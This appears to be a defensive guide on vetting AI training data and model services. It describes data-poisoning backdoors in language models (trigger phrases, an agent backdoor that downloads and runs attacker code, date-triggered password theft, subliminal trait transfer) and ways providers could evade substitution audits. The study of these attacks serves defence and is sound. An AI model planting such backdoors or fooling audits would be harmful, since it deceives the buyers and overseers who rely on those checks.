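The same formula applies to a dataset, since it is also made up of many separate items. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has a 22 percent chance of coming across one, the figure given earlier. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer would have to read about 12,000, which takes 400 hours at two minutes each. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned document they read. A reviewer who recognises only half of them needs to read twice as many, and reading more doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise any.

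For 95 percent confidence, the number of items to read is roughly three times the size of the dataset divided by the number of poisoned items:

| Items in the dataset | Poisoned items | Items to read for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | About 30 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | About 300 |
| 1 million | 250 | About 12,000 |
| 260 million | 250 | About 3.1 million |

Reading a sample is therefore practical for many fine-tuning datasets but infeasible for the much larger datasets used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The last row shows roughly how much text researchers used to train a model with 13 billion weights, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document.

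Sampling works better for electronics than for training data because counterfeiters earn money on each fake part. Someone who hid 250 fakes among a million genuine parts would earn very little, but a data poisoner needs only enough examples for the model to learn the backdoor.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

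The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were still enough, although they made up just 0.00016 percent of those models' training text.

This backdoor was very simple, and users would notice it as soon as it was active. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

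Backdoors that cause more harmful behaviour seem to need more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an AI agent produce a command to download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, and the backdoor survived three later stages of clean training. When the trigger was a kind of ordinary text and 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), a model with four billion weights produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 93 percent of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure was 20 percent in one training run and 1.4 percent in another with only 2,500 poisoned documents.

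Even 1.4 percent could be enough for an attacker with many chances. The attack also worked better on larger models, so they may need less poisoned data.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion with a password-stealing agent triggered by the system date. None of its 161 training runs produced a reliable backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Reliable backdoors became common at about 1,000. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agent often misbehaved without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

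Other backdoors can work with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91 percent with only 90 poisoned examples and a trigger based on the length of the input. Later training can deactivate a backdoor, but not always. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated it, although Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived the same kind of training.

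### Data that changes after someone lists it

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If an attacker takes over one of the addresses after the list comes out, later users receive a different image although the list hasn't changed. The maintainer may have inspected the original image and found nothing wrong.

When a domain name expires, anyone can register it and replace the images that a dataset links to there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. They bought expired domains from ten datasets and, over six months, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images from these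 domains.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the method in practice and found none.

Hashes catch this kind of substitution if the maintainer records one for each image when listing it and the user's software discards any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. As of May 2024, the position was:

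| Datasets | Protection |
|---|---|
| CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | Hashes added after the warning |
| FaceScrub and PubFig | Hashes already present, but most download scripts ignored them |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes only, which tolerate small changes and which an attacker can fool |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC | None, although all three came out after the warning |

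Users of the first six datasets also have to make sure that their download software checks the hashes. The most popular program, img2dataset, offers this as an option.

Strict hash checking can discard much of an old dataset. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC3M, 2.9 million were online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A company that relies on such a dataset should keep its own copy of the images, if it has the storage and the legal right.

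A hash offers no protection if the content was already bad when the maintainer recorded the hash. Many training datasets include Wikipedia, usually from snapshots that the site takes on a predictable schedule. If someone vandalises an article just before a snapshot, the vandalism stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later, and every copy of the snapshot matches the recorded hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5 percent of English articles this way, though the estimate doesn't account for defences such as limits on how fast one person can edit. They suggested applying editors' later corrections to each snapshot before releasing it. By their figures, editors undo about 50 percent of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day.

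### Duplicates, word counts and outliers

Software can check every item in a dataset with little compute. A duplicate search breaks each document into short overlapping phrases and looks for documents that share unusually many of them. This can reveal hundreds of documents that an attacker made from one template.

A related method compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one. If a strange string appears in 250 of a million documents but never in a similar clean collection, it will stand out. The name of a new product would stand out too, so a person has to review the results.

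Word counts work very well against crude poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested them on a standard dataset that used the made-up word "BadMagick" as a trigger. The word counts caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. They caught only about 4 to 5 percent of subtler poisoned examples, which gave models a favourable view of a chosen person, country or religion without mentioning it. They also flagged 3.6 percent of a clean dataset, so on the subtler data they did barely better than picking examples at random.

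Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, can find a group of examples that all differ from the rest in the same way. A model turns each example into a list of numbers, x. The inspector subtracts the average list, μ, finds the direction v along which the lists vary most, and gives each example a score:

score = ((x − μ) · v)²

Suppose eight clean examples lie at 0 along this direction and two poisoned ones lie at 5. The average is 1, so each clean example scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and each poisoned one scores (5 − 1)² = 16. The inspector then removes the examples with the highest scores.

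This works only if the poisoned examples are numerous or unusual enough to determine the main direction. In the example, they produce a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4. If only 250 examples in a million are poisoned, the same gap produces a variance of about 0.006. Ordinary differences between documents, such as their subject or length, would easily outweigh it, and the method would remove unusual clean documents instead.

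Spectral signatures also failed on Draganov and colleagues' subtler data, even though every example was poisoned. After training on the filtered data, GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's chosen subject as its favourite 36 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Removing a random tenth of the examples instead gave the same range.

### Influence estimates

An influence estimate is an approximation of how much a model's behaviour would change if it had trained without a particular example. One common form is:

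influence = |g₁ · H⁻¹g₂|

Here g₂ measures how the error on the training example changes as each weight changes, and g₁ does the same for a test example. H measures the curvature of the model's overall error with respect to the weights. The result is large when the training example strongly affects the weights that matter for the test example. Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so inspectors use approximations.

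Poisoned examples often have a high influence on the model because they contradict the rest of the training data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested this on models that summarise text, using poison such as a negative summary of a positive document. The most influential 20 percent of examples included 87 to 89 percent of the poisoned ones, and the top 10 percent included 71 to 73 percent. Calculating influence for a model with 400 million weights took less than an hour on one graphics card.

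Even an incomplete search can be useful, since a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Removing 88 percent of 1,000 poisoned examples would leave 120, far fewer than the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues' attack needed. Deleting the whole top fifth would also remove many clean examples, so *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* runs a second check on the meaning of the examples in that fifth.

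To use this method, the buyer must first train a model on the suspect data. The published results are for poison that openly contradicts the clean examples, but a backdoor with a rare trigger may have little influence on tests that don't include the trigger.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review far more documents than a person can, and it can check for suspicious meaning as well as unusual words. The language model reviewer that Draganov and colleagues tested caught every example in the "BadMagick" dataset, but it also flagged 7.8 percent of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag 78,000 of a million clean documents for people to check.

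The reviewer caught about 1 percent or less of the subtler data, and at most 5.8 percent even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the attack's target was.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a reviewer with more freedom, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent investigated eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each. The harmful datasets were hard to detect because they passed ordinary content filters. In one, only 1 percent of the examples were harmful, and another used a cipher.

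| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs detected at a 1 percent false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Conversations with the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| The dataset | 23.1% |
| All tools, including the dataset, both models and safety tests that it could adapt | 56.2% |

The fine-tuning dataset was most useful for suggesting ways to test the model. In one investigation, the agent read three examples, worked out the cipher they used, and asked the original and fine-tuned models in that cipher how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model answered in the same cipher. Without the dataset, the agent would have had little reason to try that cipher.

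The false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only five harmless datasets. Giving the agent more tools did not always help, since some led it to give harmless jobs higher risk scores. A buyer should still give a reviewer access to both the data and a model trained on it, but should first try the same set-up on several trusted datasets.

### Training a small model on the data

A buyer can also train a temporary model on the suspect data and examine what it learns. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a method for text-classification datasets. The buyer measures how strongly each word pushes the temporary model towards a category. If a rare word such as "cf" makes the model label almost any review as positive, it may be a trigger. The buyer then removes the examples that contain it, discards the temporary model and trains the real one on the remaining data. This adds about 19 to 32 percent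 to the time of a single fine-tuning run.

For other kinds of data, the buyer can use the methods for inspecting finished models to look for a backdoor in the temporary model. A small model is cheaper to train but may not learn everything a larger one would. Models of every size that Souly and colleagues tested learned the gibberish backdoor, so a small model could be a good test for simple poison. Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoor depended much more on size. With the same share of poison and the ordinary-text trigger, it worked on 13 percent of prompts in a model with 600 million weights and 93 percent in one with four billion.

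How well a backdoor works also depends on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples, changing only the random starting conditions. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent, although the models' final training errors were almost identical. Since a normal-looking training run is no evidence of clean data, a buyer should train several temporary models on the data and test their behaviour.

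### Subliminal learning

All these checks look for something unusual in the data or in the behaviour it teaches. In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-authors found that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. After this training, the student is more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

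One explanation is that a model's tendencies are entangled, so a preference for an animal also slightly changes which numbers it chooses. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites an example in which making a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087". If the student has the same connections, learning to choose the teacher's numbers can also move it towards the teacher's preference, even though a reader who doesn't know about those connections sees only a list of numbers.

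In the original experiments, the trait passed between models that shared a base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later researchers have replicated the effect but disagree about how fragile it is. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. In their tests, it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50 percent with the system prompt used in training, but in 13 percent with no system prompt.

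Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that neither adapters nor a shared base model was necessary for subliminal learning. They used small models and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and pretraining data order, only 19 percent did, typically by less than one point, but some pairs showed increases of up to 61 points. Using a different base model therefore reduces the risk considerably but does not remove it.

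The effect can transfer backdoors as well as a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student that learned from the teacher's number lists, which contained neither female names nor French, answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and none with male names. However, this student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to many possible next tokens, which an ordinary downloaded dataset doesn't include.

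Another of their experiments is closer to a buyer's situation because the student was trained only on the teacher's text. The teacher had learned to count letters, and training on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27 to 60 percent. Harmful behaviour may be harder or easier to pass on than this skill, but the result shows that ordinary-looking answers can pass on more than a simple preference.

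Rewriting the data does not reliably remove a hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones matched only for how often they appeared, the Pythia students still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect. Draganov and colleagues used subliminal learning as the basis for data that worked across several model families and often still worked after another model paraphrased it.

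A buyer needs to know which model wrote a dataset as well as what the dataset contains. This is especially important for fine-tuning data, since much of it consists of answers from other models. The supplier should name the exact model version and its base model, and provide the system prompt used to generate the data. A dataset from an unknown model deserves more suspicion if that model may share a base with the one the buyer plans to train.

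If the supplier can't provide this information, the buyer can keep the questions and have a trusted model write new answers. This should be safer than paraphrasing because the new answers aren't based on the old ones. Replacing the answers would not remove a signal in the questions, so the buyer should also find out whether a model wrote them.

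## Checking that a remote service runs the model it names

Many companies use models through a provider's API and never receive the model files, so they can't check hashes or compare weights. They have to judge from the model's answers whether the provider runs the named model or a smaller, compressed or altered one.

The closest parallel in electronics is a commercial chip re-marked as a military one. Both may work at room temperature, so a laboratory also tests the part at the limits of the military temperature range, often −55 and 125 °C, where a commercial chip may fail. Unlike a re-marked chip, which behaves the same whoever tests it, a provider can read each request before choosing which model answers it.

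*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested three unofficial resellers, which customers use to avoid high prices or regional restrictions. It checked eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each reseller, and 11 of the 24 services did not match the model named. One service sold as GPT-4o mini gave answers that resembled those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. This count may overstate the cheating, because four of the services matched a more expensive model than the one sold, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, and a dishonest reseller would have no reason to make that swap.

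### Why benchmark scores are weak evidence

The obvious test is to ask the service a set of standard questions and compare its score with the published one. Unfortunately, small differences in accuracy take a great many questions to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of telling accuracy p₁ from p₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the buyer needs this many questions for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

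Telling a model that scores 80 percent from one that scores 78 percent takes about 6,500 questions per model (7.84 × 0.3316 / 0.0004). Asking both models the same questions reduces the number, but a compressed model's score often differs from the original's by much less than two points. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.84. Detecting that gap would take roughly 250,000 questions per model, and MMLU has about 14,000.

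Two different models can score almost the same on a benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B came within 1.7 points of GPT-4o mini on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It fell 11 points behind on AIME, a mathematics competition, but AIME has only 30 questions, so the gap is about three answers.

A provider that keeps its temperature setting secret can also blame a low score on it. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and a high setting lowers scores. A dishonest provider can avoid a low score by recognising well-known benchmark questions and sending them to the genuine model.

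A large drop in accuracy is still a good reason to reject a service. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. The identity check had matched all three to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a buyer who relied on it alone would have missed the drop.

### Comparing answers with those of a trusted copy

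A more sensitive approach is to compare the whole range of answers that two services give. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test of this kind:

1. The buyer chooses about 25 prompts, such as unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. They collect about ten answers to each prompt from the provider and ten from a trusted copy, using the same settings.
3. They take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
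4. They add the average number of matches within each set, then subtract twice the average number between the sets. The result is the distance between the two services.
5. They shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, they flag the provider.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the provider's model answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two answers within each set have the same word in two positions. Answers from different sets match in 0.5 positions on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would average zero.

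In the median experiment, the test caught compressed and watermarked models 77.4 percent of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and her co-authors used it on 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. This doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model, because its answers were also unusually alike, which a lower temperature could explain. Liang, one of the co-authors, co-founded Together AI, which was among the providers that passed every test, but the company did not see the results before publication.

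Cai and colleagues got much weaker results. On smaller models, the test usually caught less than 20 percent of compressed copies. On larger ones, when the provider used the compressed copy for only a fifth of requests, the test flagged the provider about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

Honest providers cause a further problem because they use different temperatures, software and system prompts (standing instructions that the provider adds to each request). Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. The buyer runs the named model and calculates how improbable it makes each of the provider's answers:

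z = (answer's improbability − expected improbability) / standard deviation

If an answer scores 69 where the model's own answers would average 45 with a standard deviation of 6, its z is 4. Changing the temperature shifts every answer's z in the same direction, so the buyer first finds the temperature that brings the average z closest to zero. Even then, a substitute model's answers tend to have z far above zero. The buyer counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that number with the highest count that honest settings normally produce, which was seven out of 200 in one experiment.

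The false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 services believed to be honest. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used a few minutes of graphics card time. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but sent some requests to another model.

| Model substituted | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
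|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same older model on different servers, so small differences in how a provider runs a substitute can hide it completely. The test also flagged one service in at least 79 percent of audits because that service openly added its own system prompt.

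Mei and colleagues counted 4-bit copies among the honest settings, so their test isn't meant to catch compression. A buyer who is paying for full precision would have to exclude those copies and recalculate the threshold. The choice of prompt matters too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of requests needed to catch a substitution as:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

The number of requests a buyer needs to detect a substitute model depends on the share of requests the provider diverts to it, the chance that a diverted answer reveals the substitute, and the acceptable chance of missing it. For a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model, the best prompt had a 42 percent chance of revealing the substitute in each diverted answer. With 10 percent of requests diverted and a 5 percent chance of a miss, the buyer would need about 72 requests. Another prompt was useless because its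 chance was 6 percent, barely above the false alarm rate.

All these tests need only ordinary text from the provider, but the buyer also needs a trusted copy of the model, which they can run locally only if the weights are public. A dishonest provider could try to spot the test and answer it with the genuine model. Gao and colleagues' method is easier to spot because it repeats the same prompts, while Mei and colleagues' method sends many ordinary prompts once each. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another test that uses ordinary prompts, but its developers had not tried it against a provider who knew the method.

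### Fingerprint prompts

Fingerprint prompts are questions that different models tend to answer differently. The simplest is "Which company made you?", but a system prompt can instruct the model to give a false answer. Even a correct answer usually identifies only the model's family, not its size or numerical precision.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses five prompts that each ask for a pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The buyer collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the maker's official API, then 50 to each from the reseller. Because the official API serves as the reference, the test also works for models whose weights are secret.

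Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers from the official model are the number 7, compared with 15 of 50 from the reseller's. By a standard chi-squared test, if both were the same model, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 38,000 tests. The method combines the results from all five prompts and gives the most weight to the strongest evidence, so a large gap on one prompt can be enough to indicate a different model.

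Miao and colleagues tried every swap among 16 current models. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5 percent of decisions were correct. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of up to $0.96 for the official answers. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and reports catching all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money. It flagged none of 16 genuine services, but with so few services tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 17 percent.

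These fingerprints are sensitive to harmless changes. When Miao and colleagues added an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, the genuine DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99 percent of audits. The provider should therefore disclose its system prompt and settings so the buyer can use the same ones with the official API.

A request to pick a number, repeated 50 times, is also easy to recognise. A reseller could send those requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The buyer can make the requests harder to recognise by spreading them over several days and accounts.

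### Token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These probabilities reveal far more than the text alone, because a small change to the weights can alter them without changing the chosen token.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for model changes that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. An unchanged model still returns slightly different probabilities each time, because the provider processes requests in batches and on different machines. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. If the averages for two tokens move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.70 and −1.00, the mean absolute difference is 0.20. To check whether this is more than normal variation, the test repeatedly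 shuffles the samples between the two periods and recalculates the difference.

This could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. A buyer can also compare the probabilities with those from a local copy of the model, but differences in software and hardware make the comparison less exact.

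The test requires the provider to disclose the probabilities. Only 23 percent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, did so. A dishonest provider can stop returning them, or it could recognise a repeated test prompt and return probabilities from the genuine model.

### Hardware attestation and signed responses

Hardware attestation lets a customer check which model is running without inferring it from the model's answers. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor described earlier for training records. The processor measures the software that starts there and signs a report of the result. That software checks the hash of the weights and creates a key for encrypting the customer's connection. The customer verifies the report before sending requests over that connection.

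Cai and colleagues built such a service with an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one NVIDIA H100. It produced about 3 percent fewer tokens per second than an unprotected service when handling 64 simultaneous requests, and 15 percent fewer when handling a single request.

The provider has to publish the program that runs the model so customers know which measurements to expect, but it can keep the weights private. Anyone can calculate the correct hash for an open model, but the hash of a secret model shows only that the provider is using the same weights as before, unless the model's maker confirms the hash. A dishonest provider could still attest one server for auditors and send customers to another, so customers need to verify the report for the connection that carries their real work. They also have to trust the processor's maker.

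A provider could also sign each response. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a signature that covers the model's name, the hash of its weights, the time, and the hashes of the request and response. The document is an Internet-Draft that Sharif submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. It is not a standard, and version 00 expired on 2 October 2026.

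On its own, a signed response shows only which model the provider claims to have run. A dishonest provider could attach the genuine model's hash to an answer from a cheaper model, in tests as well as in real work. Sharif's design can include a hardware report that ties the signing key to a particular set of weights, which would prevent this if the key never left the protected hardware. Even without the hardware, a signature would give the buyer evidence in a later dispute, because the provider could not deny having made the claim.

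### Before and after acceptance

Before accepting a service, a buyer can ask the provider to state in the contract the exact model version, its numerical precision, the default settings, any added system prompt and any model that takes over at busy times. The buyer should then try the chosen test on the maker's own API to see how often it gives a false alarm. The buyer should test the provider through an ordinary account, with prompts that resemble the buyer's real work, including some hard ones.

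A pass applies only to the period of the test, because a provider can replace a model at any time without delivering anything new to the user. Honest providers also change their models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting changes in eight of 53 services monitored for 23 days. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

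One method uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At the lowest temperature, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the model can make it return only one of them. The buyer records 50 answers to each of five such prompts at acceptance and collects three more at each check. The method doesn't require token probabilities, and hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service. A software update could also trigger an alarm, so the buyer should respond to one by repeating the full identity test and asking the provider what changed.

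## Combining test results into a decision to accept or reject

When a buyer runs several tests on a model, usually some raise alarms, some find nothing wrong and some don't work on that model. The buyer then has to decide whether to use it. Electronics laboratories face the same problem, because tests of the same fake part often disagree.

### Sixteen parts, none genuine

GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes an undercover purchase in which investigators set up a fictitious company, joined two internet platforms for trading parts, and bought 16 military-grade parts, none of them legitimate. Suppliers filled four orders for invented part numbers, and GAO didn't send those parts to a laboratory because no maker had ever produced such parts. The other 12 had real part numbers, and the laboratory found that all of them were suspect counterfeits.

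Seven of the 12 were obsolete or rare parts, with these results:

| Test | What it examines | Parts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Markings, surfaces and leads | 7 of 7 |
| Opening the package | The silicon chip inside and its markings | 6 of 7 |
| Electron microscopy | Fine traces of sanding and re-marking | 5 of 7 |
| Elemental analysis | The metals in the leads | 4 of 7 |
| X-ray | The size and layout of the chip and wires | 2 of 7 |
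| Package dimensions | Whether the part is the right size | 1 of 7 |
| Solderability | Whether the part solders properly | 0 of 7 |

Different tests detect different defects. Only one electronic part passed inspection after the laboratory opened it, and it was the only one with the wrong dimensions. Two voltage regulators passed X-ray and electron microscopy, but their terminals contained no lead (Pb), although military specifications require at least 3 percent. On another part, a strong solvent exposed traces of a different maker's name and part number.

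Visual inspection looks like the best test here, but the seven parts included no genuine ones, so the results don't show how often it would reject a good part. Dropping the solderability test would also be a mistake, because it caught one of the other five parts, which GAO had ordered with date codes later than the end of production.

The laboratory marked a test "N/A" when it didn't apply to a part. Scanners on model hubs can be less clear. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Protect AI's scanner reports "No issue" for a file format it doesn't support. A buyer shouldn't record that result as a pass.

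### How much testing to do

Laboratories can use SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) to decide how many tests a part needs. The standard applies once a buyer has decided to use parts that come from a broker or independent distributor, or that lack a traceable history. Azarian's *SAE AS6171* (2022) lists three risks that determine the amount of testing: the chance that the supplier's part is counterfeit, the effect on the product if the part fails, and the worst consequence if the product fails. Shortages and earlier problem reports can change the score, which puts the part at one of five levels.

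*Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (Tehranipoor, 2018) sets out the tests for each level. The table shows the main additions at each level. Its last two columns, which are not part of the standard, suggest how a company could adapt the levels to models.

| Risk | Tests added for a chip | Comparable use of a model | Checks added for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Visual inspection, elemental analysis | Trials on an isolated machine | Source, hashes and file inspection |
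| Low | Opening the package, X-ray, acoustic microscopy | Drafts that a person checks | Comparison of the weights with the base model |
| Moderate | Key functions at room temperature | Answers sent straight to customers | Trigger search and review of the training data |
| High | All functions across the temperature range | An agent that can change records | Trials with real tools in an isolated copy of the system |
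| Critical | Temperature cycling and burn-in | An agent with a command line | Private tests, and a strong preference for the maker's own release |

If a laboratory has no information about the risk, it uses the moderate level. Azarian's example for a complex chip has ten tests and a target of 65 percent confidence in detecting defects. AS6171 lists 69 defects, and a test plan's coverage is its average confidence of detecting those relevant to the part. A plan can have high coverage and still be unable to detect one of these defects. For example, if it has a 90 percent chance of detecting each of nine defects and no chance of detecting a tenth, its coverage is 81 percent.

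SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) requires the laboratory to tell the customer which defects its test plan would miss or cover poorly. Model inspectors could easily adopt this rule. A report that says "no backdoor found" is much more useful if it adds that nobody searched for triggers based on a topic or a date.

The coverage figures exclude tampered parts, which are the closest equivalent of a trojaned model. In September 2022, Azarian reported that the standard did not yet cover them and that a subgroup was developing tests.

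Laboratories also have better data than model inspectors for choosing tests. Auburn University's *CVAT* tool finds the combination of tests with the best coverage for a given budget and time. It uses experts' ratings and the results of a trial in which several laboratories examined comparable sets of genuine and suspect parts. Published detection rates for backdoor scanners mostly come from different collections of models, so a buyer can't safely compare them.

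The Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana, uses a points system to combine test results. In 2016, GAO reported that the centre gives more weight to more reliable tests and reports a part as suspect once its total reaches a threshold. The process generally takes between a week and a month. In an invented example with a threshold of 60, scratches might score 10 points, the wrong metal 30 and another maker's name on the chip 80. A part with scratches and the wrong metal would total 40 and not be reported, but the wrong name alone would be enough to report it.

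A points system would work for models too, provided the points reflect how much each result changes the chance that a model is malicious. That chance also depends on how common malicious models were to begin with.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a test catches 90 percent of malicious models and has a false positive rate of 1 percent. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models, all among the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. The table shows how the test would perform on those repositories and on 10,000 models from a riskier source where 1 in 100 is malicious.

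| | GGUF repositories | Risky source |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 226,310 | 10,000 |
| Malicious models | 5 | 100 |
| Malicious models caught | 4 or 5 | 90 |
| Clean models flagged | About 2,260 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | About 0.2% | About 48% |

The test is equally good in both columns. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of models that are malicious, s is the share of malicious models that the test catches, and f is the false positive rate.

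The figure of five comes from a single scan of the files for malware and malicious templates. It does not measure backdoors in the weights, and nobody knows how common such backdoors are.

Real scanners have much the same problem. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran several scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which only eight, or about 1.4 percent, were malicious.

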